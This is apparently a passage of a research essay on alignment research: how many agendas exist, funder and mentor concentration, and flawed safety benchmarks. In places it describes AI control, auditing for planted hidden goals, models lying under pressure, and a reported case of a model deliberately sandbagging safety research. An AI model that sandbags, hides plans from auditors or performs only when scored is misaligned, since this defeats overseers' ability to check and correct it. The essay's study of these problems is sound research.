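Whether a proxy metric does more good than harm depends largely on how researchers can raise their scores. Smaldino and McElreath argue that researchers will exploit a metric if that is easier than improving their work. A scientist can publish more papers by splitting a study or testing hypotheses carelessly, but labelling thousands of unseen photographs correctly is much harder without a better method. The test must also measure something close to what the field wants. Researchers can check whether a program has recognised a cat, but they have no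 comparable way to check whether a highly capable AI system will keep doing what its developers intend. A safety benchmark can therefore be hard to cheat on and still measure the wrong thing.

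## Has growth widened or narrowed the range of alignment agendas?

Alignment researchers have started several new agendas since 2022, so the complaint that the field was adding groups but not agendas is out of date. It is less clear whether researchers now spread their effort more widely. In one large set of recent publications, the effective number of agendas is 42 if they are divided finely and 4.5 if they are divided coarsely. Most of the new agendas also study the same kind of system, large language models.

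### What the field was working on in 2022

The participant who saw an explosion of new agendas in 2022 pointed to a group-by-group survey of technical alignment by the researcher Thomas Larsen. Several of the groups, such as Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and Conjecture, were less than two years old. Different groups may still follow much the same plan, and the commenter thought most of those in the survey did. In the commenter's view, nearly all new work was either interpretability, which tries to find out what happens inside a model, or an attempt to solve some near-term problem in the hope that the answer would help with later ones.

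At least one entry in Larsen's survey is evidence against the commenter's claim. Tamera Lanham had just proposed supervising language models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. This was one person's project in 2022, but by 2025 it had become chain-of-thought monitoring, with teams at the three leading AI companies. An agenda can be too small to notice when it begins, so a count of new agendas will always look lowest for the most recent years.

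In *Researching Alignment Research*, published that year, Jan Kirchner and colleagues instead used software to group papers and forum posts by their wording. They described five clusters: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, value alignment and AI governance. This method avoids relying on anyone's opinion of which agendas are distinct. But they chose the number of clusters themselves, so the result can't show how many agendas there were. The clusters are also so broad that a new agenda within one of them wouldn't change the list.

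### Seventy-four agendas

The most detailed list since then is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series by the research consultancy Arb Research. It covers work published in the year to the end of November 2025. It treats an agenda as a group of papers with similar methods or aims, or with the same leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are tightly organised programmes, while others have no leader, and the people working on them may not think they share one.

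The reviews had about 200 links to papers, posts and organisations in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. Arb Research attribute the increase both to growth and to a more thorough search. They estimate that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become only 360 in 2025, so most of that year's increase probably came from the search. They also redrew the categories in 2025 to sort agendas more by the type of solution and less by the people behind them. A change in the number of agendas between reviews would therefore be weak evidence of change in the field.

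*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is more useful for describing a single year. Excluding entries for individual companies, it lists 772 outputs under 74 agendas, grouped into seven sections.

| Section | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (understanding and controlling a model's behaviour) | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
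| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs or institutions | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

The effective number of agendas is about 42 if each of the 74 counts as a separate agenda, but about 4.5 if each section counts as one. The same review could therefore be used to argue that the field is diverse or that it is narrow.

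The strict definition, which requires an agenda to have its own account of the problem as well as its own plan, would give a number between the two. The review's website matches agendas to a list of problems that one school of thought considers central. According to *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, while six address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. Many of the 74 therefore share an account of the problem and differ mainly in their plans.

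The output counts are rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and some papers appear under several agendas. One commenter found that the three outputs listed for their organisation had correct links but invented titles, and suspected that a language model had written them. This doesn't affect the counts, because the outputs exist.

A more serious problem for the 2022 dispute is that the reviewers mostly found work that was ready to be written up as a paper. They tried to include early-stage ideas but say they generally failed. Their list will therefore miss some of the newest agendas and any older ones whose supporters rarely publish.

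### Which agendas are new?

The table shows some of the agendas in the 2025 review that became established after Larsen's survey, along with older ideas that resemble them.

| Agenda | Main idea | Older relative | Outputs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it | Confining an AI system in a "box" | 22 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Watch a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | Scalable oversight | 17 |
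| Emergent misalignment | Find out why training on one narrow bad task can make a model misbehave in general | Research on goals that generalise badly | 17 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | Scalable oversight | 4 |
| Inoculation prompting | Ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread | Methods for training models on human feedback | 4 |
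| Scientist AI | Build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals | Proposals for "oracle" AI that only answers questions | 2 |

The commenter, who counted eliciting latent knowledge as scalable oversight, would presumably count chain-of-thought monitoring and weak-to-strong generalisation as scalable oversight too. Control is more plausibly new, because its researchers plan for the case where alignment has failed, while most earlier agendas aimed to prevent that failure. Emergent misalignment also counts as new, since it began in 2025 with the finding, which few people expected, that a language model trained to write insecure code started to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

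By a strict standard, at least two new agendas have started since 2022, and by a looser one, at least six. The claim about the five years before 2022 could still be true, but any shortage of new agendas in that period didn't continue as the field doubled in size.

But new agendas have probably become rarer relative to the number of researchers. By the end of 2018, a few dozen people had started debate, iterated amplification, assistance games, agent foundations and several other agendas that are still active. Six new ones from a field of 300 to 600 is a much lower rate per person. The rate would fall even if growth did no harm, if Woods is right that founders had to invent agendas because there were none to join. It would also fall in the landscape models, where each additional researcher explores less new ground.

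Emergent misalignment also gives some evidence on whether larger fields ignore new ideas. Within about ten months of the first paper, the topic had 17 outputs, an estimated 10 to 50 people working on it and more than $1 million in funding. This speed is reassuring, but it also fits Chu and Evans's finding that successful papers in large fields become famous almost at once. The idea came from Truthful AI, whose work alignment researchers already followed. A similar discovery by an unknown student might have taken much longer to attract other researchers. Weak-to-strong generalisation started at OpenAI and got plenty of attention, but *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), another page on the review's website, estimates that only 2 to 20 people work on it.

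### Where the people are

Counts of published outputs may misrepresent how much effort goes into each agenda, because some kinds of work produce papers faster than others. Arb Research also guessed how many full-time equivalents worked on many of the agendas. It guessed 50 to 100 for sparse coding, a popular interpretability method, which had 44 outputs, and more than 100 for safeguards such as filters that block harmful answers, which had six. Company engineers may spend a year improving such a filter without publishing anything.

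The largest agenda by far is "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on examples or ratings of its answers. Most AI companies do this to every model they release, and the reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense". That is close to McAleese's total for all of technical AI safety, which clearly excludes most of these people.

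The effective number of agendas depends heavily on whether iterative alignment is included. For 23 of the black-box and interpretability agendas, the number is about 6.5 if we use the midpoint of each estimated range and count "more than 500" as 500, compared with 14 if we count the agendas' outputs instead. Without iterative alignment, both methods give about 13. The estimates are too rough for the exact figures to matter, but the result would still depend on this one agenda even if the estimates for the others were far off.

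It is reasonable either to count iterative alignment as alignment research or to leave it out. It makes models do more of what their users want, which is the ordinary meaning of alignment. But it also makes them better products, so companies would do most of it even if nobody worried about catastrophic risks. If it counts, one commercially useful agenda has outgrown the rest.

### Conference papers by subject

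Conference papers provide a longer record. The tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS sorts its 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 into 17 subjects.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
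| Ten other subjects | 240 | 10% |

The effective number of subjects is about 6.1, but this depends on how the subjects are divided. Adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and safeguards are closely related, and combining them would reduce the number to 4.2. Splitting interpretability into three equal parts would raise it to 9.

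Interpretability makes up 28 per cent of the conference papers and 26 per cent of the outputs in Arb's review, so it seems to be about a quarter of published safety research by either count. The two sources differ more on theory. Agent foundations, which studies concepts such as agency and goals mathematically, accounts for 1 per cent of the conference papers, while theory of all kinds makes up 8 per cent of Arb's list. Part of the gap comes from the difference in definition, and part probably comes from Arb's inclusion of forum posts, where much of this work appears. Counting only conference papers would make the field look narrower than it is.

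Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and papers on monitoring, deception and dangerous capabilities, which were almost absent at first, became more common. Comparisons with the early years are unreliable evidence that the field has broadened, because there were so few papers then. A sample of nine papers, the total for 2019, would typically show an effective number of about 3.9 subjects if it were drawn from the same mixture as the full set of 2,328 papers, because nine papers can't represent all the smaller subjects. A sample of 999 papers, the total for 2026, would show 6.1. Growth can therefore make a field look more than 50 per cent more diverse even if nobody's choice of subject has changed.

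Pooling the years has the opposite drawback, since it can hide how narrow each year was. If all the papers one year covered robustness and an equal number the next year all covered interpretability, the effective number would be 1 in each year and 2 overall. The distortion is limited here because 91 per cent of the papers are from 2024 or later.

Tracking a fixed set of subjects also can't reveal new agendas within them. Arb's review divides interpretability into 14 agendas, or effectively about 9 when weighted by output. Researchers could have replaced all 14 with new ones, or crowded into a single method, and the tracker would still show one subject with the same number of papers.

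Having software regroup the papers each year might solve this, but Arb Research tried automated clustering in 2025, found the results poor, and sorted the papers by hand. A fairer test of growth's effect might have independent judges compare each year's proposals with all earlier ones, without knowing the dates, and decide which had a new account of the problem or a new plan.

### Easier problems attract more people

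Even if the number of agendas has risen, most researchers might still work on only a few of them, and for bad reasons. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field selects for tractable problems whether or not they matter. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. After enough such choices, most of the remaining researchers work on problems like Bob's.

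This can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. Alice is right that she has made no progress, and funders can see Bob's results much more easily than they can judge whether those results will ever matter. Wentworth adds a second mechanism, in which a newcomer glimpses the hard part of a problem, doesn't know how to start, and switches to an easier version almost without noticing. If her colleagues treat the easier version as useful, they give her no reason to go back.

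The first mechanism can operate without growth, and growth may even weaken it. Suppose equal numbers of newcomers start on a hard agenda and an easy one each year, and each year half the people on the hard agenda and a tenth of those on the easy one give up. If the number of newcomers stays constant, the hard agenda ends up with a sixth of the researchers. If it grows by 26 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of technical staff, the hard agenda has about a third of them, because more of its members have arrived too recently to have given up. On these assumptions, the hard agenda's share would shrink most when the field stopped growing.

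The second mechanism instead affects which agenda newcomers choose at the start. Wentworth blames recruitment, arguing that most new people came through university effective altruism clubs and that typical science undergraduates lack the technical background to see a way into the hardest problems. Wentworth would rather recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community. If this is right, the problem comes from who joins, and a field could avoid it and still grow quickly.

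Wentworth's post starts from the assumption that most researchers work on the wrong problems, and doesn't try to prove it. A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation by tractability, and that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another reviewer found the description of how people avoid hard problems insightful, but doubted that good alignment research must always aim directly at solving the whole problem, since curiosity and well-developed taste can also lead to useful work.

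Arb's review gives Wentworth's argument mixed support. The reviewers judged that control, reverse engineering of models and eliciting latent knowledge all aim at the worst case, in which a capable AI system may be actively deceptive. Reverse engineering alone had an estimated 100 to 200 people, so the field hasn't simply switched to assumptions that make the problem easier. Eliciting latent knowledge, the agenda Alice abandons, had 20 to 40 people and nine outputs. But some of those outputs study models that researchers trained to keep a secret, so the researchers already know the secret and can check whether a method finds it. Wentworth could fairly describe this as the easier version of the problem.

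### The turn towards practical work

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives a more historical explanation in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that around 2015, when OpenAI was founded, the field began moving towards what he calls "pragmatic alignment". Researchers came to justify a project by the good consequences it might have, and rarely challenged colleagues who stretched such arguments to cover work that mostly made AI more capable.

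The shift began when Paul Christiano, then one of the field's leading theorists, predicted that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, alignment researchers could start work on existing methods at once. Ngo thinks Christiano has largely been proved right about this, but objects to what followed. Ngo suspects that the three prominent proposals for scalable oversight around 2018 (iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling) were roughly equivalent. Their inventors then mostly worked on the same engineering project, training models with human feedback.

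Three proposals with separate names and theories produced much the same work, so a count of agendas may be higher than the number of distinct lines of work. A list of 74 agendas could contain other cases like this.

Ngo's main example is WebGPT, a model that could search the web. Researchers who cared about alignment joined the project partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. ChatGPT later used much of WebGPT's code. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar impact if it had been trained on examples of good conversations instead of human feedback. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model over 100 times larger trained only on examples.

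Ngo's history relies partly on personal memory and concerns a few people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't show that the wider field would have been more diverse without them. The three companies also appear on at most a tenth of the tracker's papers between them, although they employ many of the people who do iterative alignment.

The dates make it unlikely that rapid growth started the shift, since the field had perhaps 30 people in 2017. As with benchmarks in machine learning, newcomers joined a field that already had the habit. Growth may still have helped the habit spread. Wentworth suggests that a company racing to build advanced AI will endorse whichever theory of alignment is most compatible with the race, and such companies can then hire more people than everyone else.

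### Mentors and funders

Newcomers may also converge because others, such as fellowship mentors, choose their research problems. In December 2026, Garg gathered the public project lists of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each project by theme.

Lists like these record what mentors want better than what fellows would have chosen. A narrow list would do little lasting harm if every fellow left after a few months with an idea of their own, but if most continued with their mentor's agenda and then became mentors, the same mix of agendas would persist for years. To find out which happens, someone would have to compare fellows' work two or three years later with their mentors' work during the fellowship. The balance between experiment and theory may already be persisting in this way. By one estimate, more than 80 per cent of full-time AI safety researchers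 do empirical work, and so do most fellowship teams.

Funding is more concentrated than mentoring. The tracker's papers acknowledge Coefficient Giving 120 times, the Long-Term Future Fund ten times and the Future of Life Institute eight times, so the effective number of funders among these three is about 1.3. If a proposal doesn't appeal to the largest funder, the researcher therefore has few comparable philanthropic funders to try.

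A field with one dominant funder can still have many agendas. Arb's review lists Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name, as a funder of at least 15 agendas, including model psychology, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), evaluations and systems of several AIs. Coefficient Giving also funded the review. A single large funder can choose to support unfashionable work, and having many small funders doesn't guarantee variety, since they might all copy each other. But if a dominant funder's staff misjudge an approach, there may be nobody else to correct the mistake.

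Neither mentors nor philanthropic funders can explain most of the pattern in conference papers, because only about 5 per cent of the papers acknowledge Coefficient Giving and most have no detectable link to any safety organisation. A professor with an ordinary university grant may work on interpretability or jailbreaks because language models are easy to obtain and conference reviewers favour such papers.

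### Following the evidence

Researchers may also have converged because they learned what kind of system would first become highly capable. In 2015 nobody knew this, so it made sense to prepare for several possibilities. By 2025 the most capable systems were all built on large language models, and alignment researchers had good reason to take this into account.

Kitcher's model shows how much difference such evidence can make. In the earlier example, a field of 100 people settled with 68 on approach A and 32 on approach B, which had at most a 30 per cent chance of success. If new evidence cuts that maximum to 10 per cent, the field settles with 91 people on A and 9 on B. Its effective number of agendas falls from 1.8 to 1.2, even though nobody has joined the field, deferred to a mentor or avoided a hard problem.

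The same evidence also led to new agendas. Chain-of-thought monitoring makes sense only for models that write out their reasoning, and nobody could have discovered emergent misalignment without language models to train. As researchers agreed on which kind of system to study, they found more questions to ask about it. This may be why both sides of the 2022 dispute can find support in later work. Woods could cite the number of distinct projects on language models, and the commenter could reply that most of them depend on the same assumptions about how advanced AI will work.

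The two sections of Arb's review that depend least on those assumptions, theory and safety by construction, have 12 agendas but only a tenth of the outputs. That share may be about right if language models remain the basis of advanced AI, and too small if they don't. Ngo also thinks researchers drew too strong a conclusion from Christiano's prediction when they lost interest in theory. Developers may well build advanced AI without understanding intelligence, but a theory of intelligence might still help to align it.

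The tracker's data could help separate these explanations, because some of its papers have a link to a safety organisation or funder and others do not. If mentors and funders have narrowed the field, the linked papers should cover fewer subjects than an equal-sized sample of unlinked papers from the same year. If researchers are mainly responding to the same evidence about language models, both groups should have moved towards the same subjects at about the same time.

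## Have measures replaced goals in alignment research?

Alignment researchers have hundreds of safety benchmarks, many of which track how capable a model is more closely than how safe it is. Yet some researchers think the field measures too little, because it has no agreed way to tell whether most of its work is succeeding.

### Does the field need more measurement?

In 2022 the commenter feared that a much larger field would chase metrics. Marks (2025), an Anthropic researcher, makes nearly the opposite complaint. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* compares alignment with neural network design, where everyone agrees that a good design lowers perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. People who design neural networks therefore know what they are trying to do and can see whether it works, which alignment researchers mostly can't. Marks thinks this makes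 the alignment field hard to grow, leaves people arguing about which directions are producing results, and gives a few leading figures too much say over what everyone else works on.

Marks proposed a measure for alignment auditing, the part of the field that investigates models for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Anthropic had already tried this as a game, in which it trained a model to have a hidden objective and four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. An AI agent can play the same game many times, so researchers can give it a new tool, such as a way to search the model's training data, and count how much more often it finds the problem. On this view, an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the agent's success rate.

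Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, arguing that great science produces new concepts and that nobody can say in advance which problems a new concept will solve. Before Darwin, for example, no biologist could have listed the puzzles that evolution would explain. Ngo also thought it healthy for junior researchers to be unsure what to work on, since the subject really is confusing. A field making rapid conceptual progress is hard to join because outsiders don't yet share its concepts. A metric would make it easier to join, but mainly by stopping that progress.

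Marks replied that Ngo was attacking a position nobody held. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and did not want people to propose them freely. The post recommended one metric, chosen after a lot of thought about auditing, and Ngo had not said what was wrong with it. Marks also argued that someone with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that nobody else can, as physicists did when they built the atomic bomb.

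This answers Ngo's general argument fairly well, but not the worry about newcomers. Ngo had accepted that Marks probably thinks carefully about why each technique works, but feared that junior researchers would learn to raise the number without thinking this through.

Other commenters did discuss the metric itself. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often catch them just by watching their behavior, and Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. Fabien Roger expected most tools to either crack a given test model easily or not help at all, so a rise in the average success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would mean little. In the longer discussion under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, another commenter added that even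 an audit that found every planted problem would not show that a new model was safe, because a capable system might hide its plans in a form auditors don't know to look for.

When Marks wrote the post, there was only one good test model for open-ended audits, and it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. In March 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-authored, added 56 more, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour such as secret loyalty to a country. This greatly reduces the shortage, but the researchers planted all of these behaviours. Marks had warned that techniques proven only on planted problems might fail on those that arise by accident in ordinary training.

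In a separate online discussion about whether AI safety researchers should work in universities, one participant said that the field was expanding rapidly and that people could gain a great deal of status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. Without rigour or metrics to check those claims, the participant argued, researchers had an incentive to announce new research directions, invent terminology, use mathematics to impress and seek the approval of insiders. The participant thought researchers might resist this incentive because most people in the field believe its work is too important to clutter with papers written only for their careers.

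Nobody has counted how often this happens, so the complaint remains an impression. Metrics also wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since critics have described the same showy mathematics and misleading terms in machine learning, which has plenty of metrics. Another participant suggested that a very new idea doesn't need rigour, but a long argument in which people keep misunderstanding each other does. If so, the need for measurement depends more on the age of an agenda than on the size of the field. Someone else pointed out that the harm rigour does is hard to see, because people can see the progress a rigorous field has made but not the ideas it discouraged.

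### Safety scores that rise with capability

Before Marks's proposal, researchers had built many safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could score well on them just by being more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum, which they used as each model's capability score, accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the test scores. They compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on that benchmark.

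| What the benchmark is supposed to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on hard tasks | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
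| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table were as good at measuring capability as tests designed to do so. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. They called the result "safetywashing", because a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

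One of their examples shows how a score can mix the two. Suppose two models always know how likely they are to be right. Model A says it is 90 per cent sure of each answer and gets 90 per cent of them right, while model B says 60 per cent and gets 60 per cent right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, so lower is better:

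A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

A scores better only because it has more knowledge. But if a researcher compares two ways of calibrating the same model, knowledge stays about the same and the Brier score is a good guide. The same is true of many of the benchmarks in the table, so the finding doesn't mean that half of safety research is really capability research. That depends on how people use the benchmarks, which Ren and colleagues didn't survey. They did give one clear case of misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are stated in the text, only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported its models' accuracy on them as a safety result.

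A low correlation isn't a sign of quality either, since a benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero. With only 26 models, even the −0.37 correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions could be due to chance.

*Safetywashing* recommended that new benchmarks separate safety from capability. Several of the same researchers then built such a benchmark, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models say what they believe rather than whether their beliefs are correct. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. Such a benchmark makes it harder to pass off a larger model as a safer one.

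Later work found further problems with the older benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that says "John" may be biased or may reason badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so the warning in *Safetywashing* seems to have had little effect on them.

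Desai and colleagues caution that benchmarks can disagree because they measure different behaviours. Refusing to help a criminal and refusing to give medical advice are both refusals, but a model might be good at one and bad at the other. Not all of their results suggest safetywashing, either. On tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse, so a company could not use those scores to advertise a bigger model.

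Some scores have simpler flaws. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and say which were unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

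About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 of 0.69, from a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy fixes this flaw by giving equal weight to the safe records, but it still had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. More capable models will probably always do better on a good test of recognising danger, because the task itself takes ability.

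Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of the 18 models tested on both, Llama-3.1-8B looked the safest on AgentHarm, yet it recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Incompetence may explain both results, because the model is small and an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores well on AgentHarm. Scores on the two benchmarks had seemed inversely related across the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across all 18 the correlation was 0.02. Other findings based on a few models could disappear in the same way.

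*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a wider review covering 210 safety benchmarks, suggests why such scores may be a poor guide to actual harm. Of these benchmarks, 170 tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, 166 relied mainly on pass rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm. Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 85 per cent of those about sexual content, but requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common in a large sample of real conversations. Multiplying the share of test prompts answered by the frequency of real requests, as Yu and colleagues propose, gives about 11 answered requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. (Their table has a lower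 figure for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula.) This calculation still leaves out severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could matter more than many answers about sexual content.

These studies show that many safety benchmarks are poor measures, but provide much weaker evidence that the field's growth is to blame. More researchers and grant money give people more reason to label their work as safety research, as Ren and colleagues suggest, but nobody has checked whether benchmarks got worse as the field expanded.

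### The case of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come closer to what the commenter predicted. Many alignment researchers quickly adopted them and compared them using scores that were only proxies for usefulness.

An SAE is a tool for interpretability. When a language model reads a piece of text, its neurons produce a long list of numbers, called activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents concepts by combinations of neurons. Ten neurons can form 45 different pairs, so combinations allow far more concepts than there are neurons. An SAE tries to undo this by rewriting the activations in terms of a much larger set of "features", of which only a few are active at a time. The simplest version works like this:

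f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

Here x is the list of activations, f is the list of features, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The second line approximates the activations using the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the loss small. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the second part penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature will then match a concept people can recognise.

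Better scores for reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee that the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are more useful. Suppose a text mentions a red car. An SAE could use one feature for "red" and another for "car", or a single feature for "red car". If both rebuild the activations equally well, the single feature scores better because it is sparser. But someone who uses the "red" feature to find everything red will then miss red cars.

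*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says SAEs had been the hot topic of this kind of interpretability for the previous year and a half. It also says that most studies had judged them by proxies such as reconstruction error, and that few had carefully compared them with simpler methods. Nobody has properly counted the people who worked on SAEs. The closest estimate is Arb Research's guess of 50 to 100 full-time equivalents for sparse coding in 2025.

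In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes did better and took little compute, and the team stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They found that simple methods could match SAEs on jobs where SAEs had at first seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data.

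These results are less independent than they look, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. A probe also needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas people hoped that SAEs would reveal things nobody had thought of. Auditing tests this more directly, since the agent doesn't know the hidden problem in advance. In the experiments Marks described, the tools that helped the agent most included interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data.

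The basic reason for using SAEs has also come into question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons can give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do. They used neurons to trace how a model's parts work together, without training an SAE first. Other researchers still use SAEs. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool and introduced a new variety.

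This was probably herding in part, since dozens of people improved SAEs for more than a year before many of them asked whether a much simpler method would do. But interpretability researchers published the negative findings themselves, and at least one leading team changed its plans as a result. This correction came much faster than in psychology, where low statistical power remained a problem for half a century.

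It also isn't clear that growth caused the reliance on proxies. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check the features against one, and a field of ten people would have had the same difficulty. Growth may have led more people to spend time on the proxies before somebody ran the practical test, but it may also have made it more likely that somebody would run it.

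Researchers could make this correction because there are right answers about which prompts are harmful. The case supports both Marks and Ngo. A bad metric misled people, as Ngo would expect, and researchers discovered this by using a better one. Many other questions in alignment can't be tested this way, so a mistake there could last much longer.

If everyone had dropped SAEs after two related studies, that could also have been a mistake, like abandoning the treatment in Zollman's example. Anthropic's decision to continue protects against this. Distinguishing herding from correction would require counting how many people worked on SAEs each year before and after 2025, and checking whether those who left chose their next method for its results on practical tasks or because it was newly popular.

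### Research tasks for AI systems

Metrics have become more important to the field because AI systems can now do some of its research, and these systems are easiest to use on tasks with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems invent training methods and data to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once, while keeping most of its general ability. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvements generalised to some extent. But if the benchmarks are poor measures, an AI system that is good at raising scores may find ways to raise them without meeting the goal much faster than a person would.

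In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (November 2026), LessWrong user frmsaul called for one large benchmark of AI safety research. It would consist of tasks whose results anyone can check, such as auditing games and making a model resist jailbreaks, so people could give them even to an AI system they don't trust. It would also show researchers which models are good at which tasks, and companies might compete to top its leaderboard. Benchmarks already exist for AI systems that speed up the development of more capable AI, and frmsaul wants safety research to improve as quickly. Existing safety benchmarks, such as AuditBench, are small and specialised.

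Such a benchmark might also catch a model that deliberately does safety research badly. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this. A model that did well at other research but poorly on safety tasks would arouse suspicion, but the benchmark would miss one that did its best only when it expected to be scored.

The post accepts that people would still have to do several kinds of work that are hard to score, such as deciding which metrics are worth raising, working out how AI might cause harm, and interpreting surprising results. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* also treats evaluation as a central difficulty, even when AI systems aren't working against their users. In the SAE case, if researchers had set AI systems to reduce reconstruction error in 2023, they might soon have had thousands of better-scoring SAEs and still not have known that a linear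 probe would be enough.

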